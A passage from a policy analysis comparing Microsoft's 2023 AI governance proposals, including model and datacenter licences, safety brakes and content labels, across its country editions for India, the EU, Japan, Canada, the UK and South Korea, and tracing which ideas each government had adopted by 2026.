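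Accounts differ on how strict the guidelines are. Construction World's *India Unveils Risk-Based AI Governance Framework* reports that they "do not permit unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". The consultancy EY, in *AI governance guidelines*, welcomed the absence of mandatory due diligence or a new regulatory body. Both can be right, because the guidelines leave enforcement to each sector's regulators, who can restrict a system only under their existing powers.

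India's first binding AI rules covered deepfakes. In February 2026 the government amended its IT rules to define AI-generated content and require online platforms to remove it within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it. It also proposed that labels stay visible for as long as an artificial image or video is on screen, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The same year India held its AI Impact Summit, after which ministries submitted about 762 suggestions for using AI in government. Nadkarni notes that this was mainly about adoption, not regulation.

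By the summer the ministry had changed its mind about an AI law. In June Vaishnaw said one was needed because the world had changed since the Information Technology Act. Azdhan (2026) pointed out in *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law, reversing MeitY’s own position* that this contradicted his 2023 answer to Parliament. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, had ruled out a standalone law in December, but in July he said the time had probably come for one and that the ministry would consult and start drafting.

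On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He wanted it to cover safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and skills, but said that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" (The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026)). This left more to companies than Microsoft had proposed in 2023.

The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December. MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models as a reason for the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The ministry may now give frontier models more attention than Vaishnaw's October list did, though its reason for the delay does not show what it will propose.

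### The five points and Indian policy

India has adopted measures similar to several of Microsoft's proposals, mostly those that required no new regulator. The table splits the third and fourth points because their parts had different outcomes.

| Microsoft's proposal | Indian policy by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Build on AI safety frameworks | Adopted in some form |
| 2. Safety brakes for critical infrastructure | Not taken up as a legal duty |
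| 3. Existing law for applications | Adopted in some form |
| 3. Licences for highly capable models | Rejected up to 2025, now open again |
| 3. Licensed datacenters and customer checks | Not taken up |
| 4. Labels for AI-made content | Adopted in some form |
| 4. Public register of high-risk systems | Not taken up |
| 4. Computing power for researchers | Adopted in some form |
| 5. Public-private partnerships | Adopted in some form |

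None of these matches is evidence that Microsoft influenced the government. India was already discussing responsible AI and the use of existing law before August 2023, and many other companies and governments were recommending the same things.

On the first point, India wrote its own guidelines and set up an AI Safety Institute to develop tests, standards and ways of assessing risk. The guidelines are voluntary, like the NIST framework, but here too the government could use its purchasing to encourage firms to follow them. Vaishnaw plans to select a panel of firms that can bid for government AI contracts, and the government could require firms to follow the guidelines before they join.

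The 2025 guidelines created no mandatory duties and the 2026 amendments concern online content, so neither requires an electricity company or its software vendor to install a safety brake. The gap is surprising because even people who want little regulation tend to count critical infrastructure as high-risk.

India has most closely followed the part of the third point that covers applications. Mohanty and Sahu listed Indian statutes that could apply to particular harms, which Microsoft's paper did not do. For example, they matched misleading claims about an AI product to the Consumer Protection Act, and discrimination in hiring to separate laws on disability, caste, pay and transgender people. Courts have also begun to apply existing laws to AI harms. In August 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes of a government minister and his family, although India has no deepfake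 statute.

Existing law does not fully settle whether chatbots count as "intermediaries", which can escape liability for what their users post. When a member of Parliament asked about this in 2026, the government answered that it depends on the service and what the AI does. If a chatbot misinformed a farmer about a pension, the farmer would still not know whom to sue.

India can fairly be said to have rejected model licences up to 2025, though no minister seems to have addressed Microsoft's version. The government tried a permission rule, withdrew it, and then issued guidelines that created no new regulator, not even the authority TRAI had proposed. The promised law reopens the question. Datacenter licences and checks on cloud customers did not get even as far as model licences. MeitY approves cloud providers against a basic standard, but this practice predates Microsoft's proposal, and the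 Observer Research Foundation's report mentions it only as a possible model for AI.

India did more on the fourth point. Its rules on deepfakes go beyond the labels Microsoft asked for by also requiring removal. The guidelines' planned database of AI incidents is useful but can't replace a public register, which lets people see which systems are in use before anything goes wrong. For researchers, the government funded its own programme, the IndiaAI Mission, launched in March 2024 with about $1.3 billion over five years. By July 2026 it had awarded 686 fellowships at 178 institutions and opened 27 data and AI laboratories, with another 188 on the way.

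Partnerships were the easiest point to satisfy because Microsoft had defined them so loosely that almost any joint project would qualify. The 58 AI centres of excellence that the government is setting up with states and industry certainly do.

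## The papers for Europe, Japan, the UK, Canada and South Korea

Microsoft based most of its foreign editions on two texts. For Japan, as for India, it edited the long paper of May 2023 and kept the request for a new regulator. For Canada and the United Kingdom, it edited a much shorter chapter that Brad Smith had written for Europe, in which the request for licences is easy to miss. The South Korean paper is largely new and has the plan's five points in an appendix.

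### Europe: a plan for a law already in draft

When Smith presented his chapter in Brussels in June 2023, the European Parliament had already voted on the AI Act and was negotiating the final text with the EU's other institutions. It was too late to propose a new system, so he matched each of his five points to the bill.

Most of Microsoft's proposals fitted the EU's AI bill. The bill sorted AI systems by risk, and developers of high-risk systems would have to test them, reduce the risks and keep monitoring them after sale. Smith supported all of this, as well as the rules for telling people when they are dealing with a machine and making AI-generated content easy to identify. The planned EU database of high-risk systems was close to the public register that Microsoft wanted.

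Smith asked for more on purchasing than Microsoft had in May, when it wanted vendors to vouch for themselves. He suggested that public bodies buying high-risk systems could require certificates from third-party auditors. An outside audit is much more valuable than a vendor's word, though it costs more. Smith repeated the suggestion in his chapter for Canada, but Microsoft's advice on purchasing for Japan doesn't include it.

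KY3C was harder to tie to the AI Act. Smith admitted that the act did not expressly require companies to know their customers, but argued that doing so would be key to meeting "both the spirit and obligations of the act". This is a stretch, because a company can meet its legal obligations without doing things the law doesn't require.

Licensing was the biggest mismatch. Smith wanted the EU to place obligations on highly capable models and the datacenters behind them, and he still wanted licensed datacenters for AI that controls critical infrastructure. But he did not ask the EU to license models or create a regulator. Instead, he put model licences into a voluntary code that he hoped the G7, a group of seven large democracies, would adopt. Countries that signed the code would write its contents into their own law. He said the riskiest systems might also need new international agencies, modelled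 on the one for civil aviation.

A voluntary code cannot license anyone, so each government would still have had to pass a law, which is the slow part. The idea still had some merit. A definition agreed by seven governments would have made it harder for a developer to move to the country with the loosest rules, and a request to add a licensing regime to the AI Act so late in the negotiations would probably have failed.

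Smith's call for countries to accept each other's safety certificates, the main new proposal in his foreword to the India edition, had appeared in the European chapter two months earlier. Both versions illustrate it with an aeroplane that can fly to New York without refitting, from Brussels in the European version and from Delhi in the Indian one.

### Japan: the Indian text with Japanese laws

The Japan edition has the same structure as the Indian one. Smith signed the foreword, Part 1 sets out the five points, and Part 3 describes AI projects in Japan. Smith opened with Japan's shrinking and ageing workforce, but again gave only the plan's five headings. Licences appear in neither the foreword nor the blog version that Microsoft posted on 5 October 2023, but in the main text Microsoft still asked for model licences, datacenter licences and a new regulator.

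Microsoft seems to have based the paper for Japan on the Indian text, not directly on the original. It reused the Indian wording, which names no countries, for the proposed US computing programme for academics, so the paper no longer mentions Japan as a candidate. It also kept a passage on the Digital India Act, just as the India edition contains a sentence about Japan. The paper still includes the stray reference to datacenters in Iowa and still says Microsoft made an announcement "last week", although by October that announcement was more than four months old. Microsoft did remove the sentence that appeared twice in the Indian text.

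The references to Japan are better than those to India. Under the first point, Microsoft described three sets of Japanese government guidelines, on AI research (2017), on the use of AI (2019) and on putting AI principles into practice (2022). The government planned to replace them by the end of 2023 with a single set for developers, deployers and users. The guidelines were an existing framework of the kind Microsoft wanted governments to build on.

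Microsoft also cited the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, under which the government screens equipment for fourteen critical infrastructure sectors, and noted that the screening might apply to AI tools critical to their operations. This was probably the most useful local reference in any of the country editions, because Japan already had a list of sectors and a procedure for checking what operators install. The government could have required a safety brake as part of that check. But Microsoft mentioned the law only under its first point. The passage on safety brakes, which begins on the same page, doesn't refer to the law and leaves the government to define the dangerous systems from scratch.

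The copyright example is odder. In 2018 Japan amended its Copyright Act to let developers use copyrighted works in machine learning. Microsoft listed this under existing legal protections for applications, straight after writing that Japan had many laws "to protect the public". The exception mainly helps companies that train models, including Microsoft. It shows that Japan can change a law quickly, but not how existing law would protect anyone from a harmful application.

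The Japanese examples fit the point on research well. The AI Strategy Council, a government advisory body, had urged the government to develop computing resources for academics, and the governing Liberal Democratic Party had suggested paying for them. In the India edition, Microsoft could cite only a policy on datasets. For the fifth point, on partnerships, its Japanese example was the Internet Governance Forum, a conference that Japan was about to host in Kyoto. This is hardly an example of a joint project, since a conference is a place to discuss policy.

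### "Agile" rules and a licence

The governing party's suggestion about computing came from its April 2023 white paper, which recommended both encouraging and regulating AI. Microsoft cited with approval the party's call for "agile" regulation, meaning rules that keep pace with the technology. Two pages later, Microsoft asked for a regulator to license highly capable models.

The two ideas are partly compatible. Microsoft wanted the licensing threshold to move from computing power to capabilities, and an agile regulator could keep revising it. But developers would also have to wait for a licence. Microsoft didn't discuss whether a new body could test models as fast as companies produce them, which a supporter of agile regulation would want to know.

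Japan also held the G7 presidency in 2023 and had started the Hiroshima AI Process, the group's talks on common rules for AI. Ministers had endorsed a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems that September. In Europe, Smith had said that model licences belonged in a G7 code. In his foreword to the Japanese paper, he praised the talks but did not ask Japan to put licences into the code, although it was the country best placed to do so.

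The G7 agreed its principles and code that October. The South Korean paper that Cho introduced lists the eleven principles. They cover matters such as risk assessment, security, incident reports and labels for AI content, and none of them requires a licence.

### Canada and the United Kingdom: benefits first

Two local Microsoft executives, Chris Barry in Canada and Clare Barclay in the United Kingdom, signed the forewords to the next two papers. Both wrote mainly about what AI could do for their country. Barry's examples include faster building permits in the city of Kelowna and wildfire forecasts in Alberta. Barclay's include monitoring puffins and salmon in Scotland. Both supported regulation, but neither mentioned licences.

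Smith's governance chapter comes late in each paper, starting on page 35 of 48 in the Canadian one and page 47 of 60 in the British one. Readers had to get through explanations of machine learning, customer stories and accounts of Microsoft's own safeguards before reaching the proposals for new law. Opening with the benefits isn't dishonest, and it may have suited readers who knew little about AI.

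For Canada, Microsoft adapted the European chapter to the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, often changing only the name of the law. Smith had written that the AI Act did not expressly include customer checks but that they would be key to its spirit and obligations. Microsoft made the same argument about the Canadian bill in nearly the same words. It also kept a remark that dividing responsibilities is "not always easy", but replaced the reference to discussions in the EU with one to discussions in Canada.

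One small wording change did affect the substance. In the paper for Europe, new laws "would require" operators to build safety brakes, but in the paper for Canada they "could require" them. Microsoft also cited the voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI systems that Canada had published while Parliament debated the bill.

The British government had decided in its AI White Paper to leave AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicine and finance, following common principles. Microsoft welcomed this for applications, where it matched the company's own advice, but wrote that the most capable models and their datacenters also needed attention and that new legislation should require safety brakes. This was its main disagreement with the government, yet Smith introduced the chapter as showing how Microsoft's plan "aligns with the UK approach to date".

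Both papers still contain the licensing proposals. A chart in each shows licences for powerful models and for the datacenters that train and run them. The British paper also lists support for a licensing regime among the commitments that Microsoft made in 2023, when the White House collected voluntary promises from AI companies. Neither chapter proposes a new national regulator, so it's unclear who would have issued the licences.

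Both chapters also repeat the request to put licences into the G7 code, although the G7 had already published the code without them. The Canadian chapter mentions the publication one page before it explains what the code should contain.

The Canadian and British papers contain other traces of the European original. Microsoft left the flight from Brussels to New York unchanged in the Canadian paper. In the British paper it changed the departure city to London, but printed in large type a promise to test its systems "Even before the AI Act is implemented", although the United Kingdom had left the EU and had no AI Act. Microsoft also calls the UK's AI safety summit "upcoming" in the British chapter and elsewhere praises it as a past event.

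The papers also differ on who must build a safety brake. Those for India and Japan assign the duty to the developer, while those for Europe, Canada and the United Kingdom assign it to the operator. The difference comes from which text Microsoft copied, and nothing in the papers suggests that the company chose it for local reasons.

### South Korea: the plan in an appendix

Willy Cho, the head of Microsoft Korea, signed the South Korean paper, and the National Information Society Agency, a government body, supported its publication. Microsoft built the paper around the Digital Bill of Rights, a non-binding charter from September 2023. The charter has 28 articles under five principles, which President Yoon summarised as freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. For each principle, the paper compares what South Korea, other governments and Microsoft were doing.

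Appendix D summarises the five-point plan in a few paragraphs, from page 76, with the usual charts. The summary keeps the licensed datacenters and the chart that shows licences for models, but doesn't mention a new regulator. The main text mentions licensing once, in a table of ways to put the charter's article on ethical development into practice. The table lists "A licensing scheme for highly advanced models" without explaining it.

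Cho made five proposals for frontier AI in his foreword, ahead of the Seoul safety summit. He wanted governments, companies and others to agree on common safety standards, invest more in evaluating models, adopt policies for managing risk, be more open about capabilities and dangers, and improve their internal oversight. He did not propose a licence for models, though one could have included all five measures.

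South Korea's approach may explain his caution. According to the paper, the country had avoided new mandates, and its draft AI law would let products enter the market first, with the rules adjusted afterwards. The paper describes this approach favourably but never addresses its conflict with licensing, under which the regulator decides before a product is released.

The South Korean paper also contains some of the most specific legal advice in the series. In the main text, Microsoft notes that South Korean policy treated every company in the AI industry as a "business operator", while the EU, the United States and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, distinguished developers of AI systems from companies that deploy them. Microsoft suggests that South Korea reconsider its draft law on this point. This advice applies the third point of the plan, different duties for different layers,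 to an actual bill. Microsoft gave no comparable advice on the Digital India Act.

### The six papers compared

| Paper | Signed by | Place of the five points | Main local law or policy | Model licences | Datacenter licences | New regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, June 2023 | Brad Smith | His chapter | AI Act, in draft | Through a G7 code | For AI controlling infrastructure | International agencies possible |
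| India, August 2023 | Brad Smith | Part 1 | Data protection law; proposed Digital India Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan, October 2023 | Brad Smith | Part 1 | Economic Security Promotion Act; Copyright Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, November 2023 | Chris Barry; chapter by Smith | Last chapter | Proposed AI and Data Act | In a chart and through a G7 code | Yes | International agencies possible |
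| UK, February 2024 | Clare Barclay; chapter by Smith | Last chapter | AI White Paper | In a chart and through a G7 code | Yes | International agencies possible |
| South Korea, April–May 2024 | Willy Cho | Appendix D | Digital Bill of Rights; draft AI law | In a table and the appendix | In the appendix | Not in the summary of the plan |

India and Japan received the most demanding version of the plan. The simplest explanation is that different teams started from different documents. If Microsoft had been deliberately asking for more where governments had less law in place, Canada and the United Kingdom would probably not have received the milder text, since Canada had only a bill and the United Kingdom only a white paper.

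### The laws in force in 2026

None of the five jurisdictions licenses frontier models:

- **European Union:** The AI Act, in force since August 2024, obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need a licence.
- **Japan:** The AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on companies' cooperation and contains neither licences nor fines.
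- **Canada:** Bill C-27 lapsed in January 2025, and the country has no general federal AI law and no licence for frontier models.
- **United Kingdom:** The government still relies mainly on existing regulators, and AISI tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, not as a condition of a licence.
- **South Korea:** The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, separates developers from companies that use AI in their services and adds safety duties for the largest models, without licensing them.

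The European and South Korean laws come closest to what Microsoft proposed in 2023. Both use training compute to identify the largest models, as Microsoft advised for a first threshold. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations and South Korea at 10^26, whereas Microsoft never suggested a number. Many of the duties also resemble Microsoft's licence conditions. But a licence would require the regulator's approval before a developer could release a model, whereas these laws let the developer go ahead and require the regulator to find a reason to intervene.

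### Microsoft's view of licensing after 2023

Smith was still arguing for licences on 12 September 2023, between the India and Japan editions, when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. The two senators had just proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced AI models, and Smith welcomed their plan.

The request became less prominent in Microsoft's later papers. It is in the main text for Japan, in charts for Canada and the United Kingdom, and mostly in an appendix for South Korea. Cho wrote far more about Microsoft's "AI Access Principles" of early 2024, eleven promises about competition. Microsoft promised, for example, to let developers choose how to sell their models and to let customers move their data to another cloud company. These promises are relevant to the suspicion that licensed datacenters would favour the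 largest cloud firms, but no regulator enforces them.

In February 2025 Microsoft published a Frontier Governance Framework for its own models, following a pledge it and other developers had made at the Seoul summit. It promised to check whether a model could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or could act dangerously on its own, and to add safeguards before release. In 2023 it had wanted a regulator to require much the same checks. Under the framework, Microsoft itself would decide whether a model had passed, although it had argued in the global paper that society should not depend on developers' self-restraint.

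Smith returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing on how the United States could win the AI race. He asked for faster permits for electricity projects, more skilled workers, support for research and export rules that would let American companies sell AI abroad. He did not renew the call for licences in his prepared testimony. Sam Altman, whose request for licences Microsoft had endorsed two years earlier, told the same hearing that requiring government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous.

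Smith did not go that far. The hearing was about competition with China, so his silence on licences is weaker evidence than an explicit reversal would be. But he passed up an obvious opportunity to defend the proposal while its best-known supporter was abandoning it. His advice on exports kept part of the datacenter proposal. He wanted the government to drop limits on the number of advanced chips that many countries could buy, but keep security requirements for the datacenters housing them.
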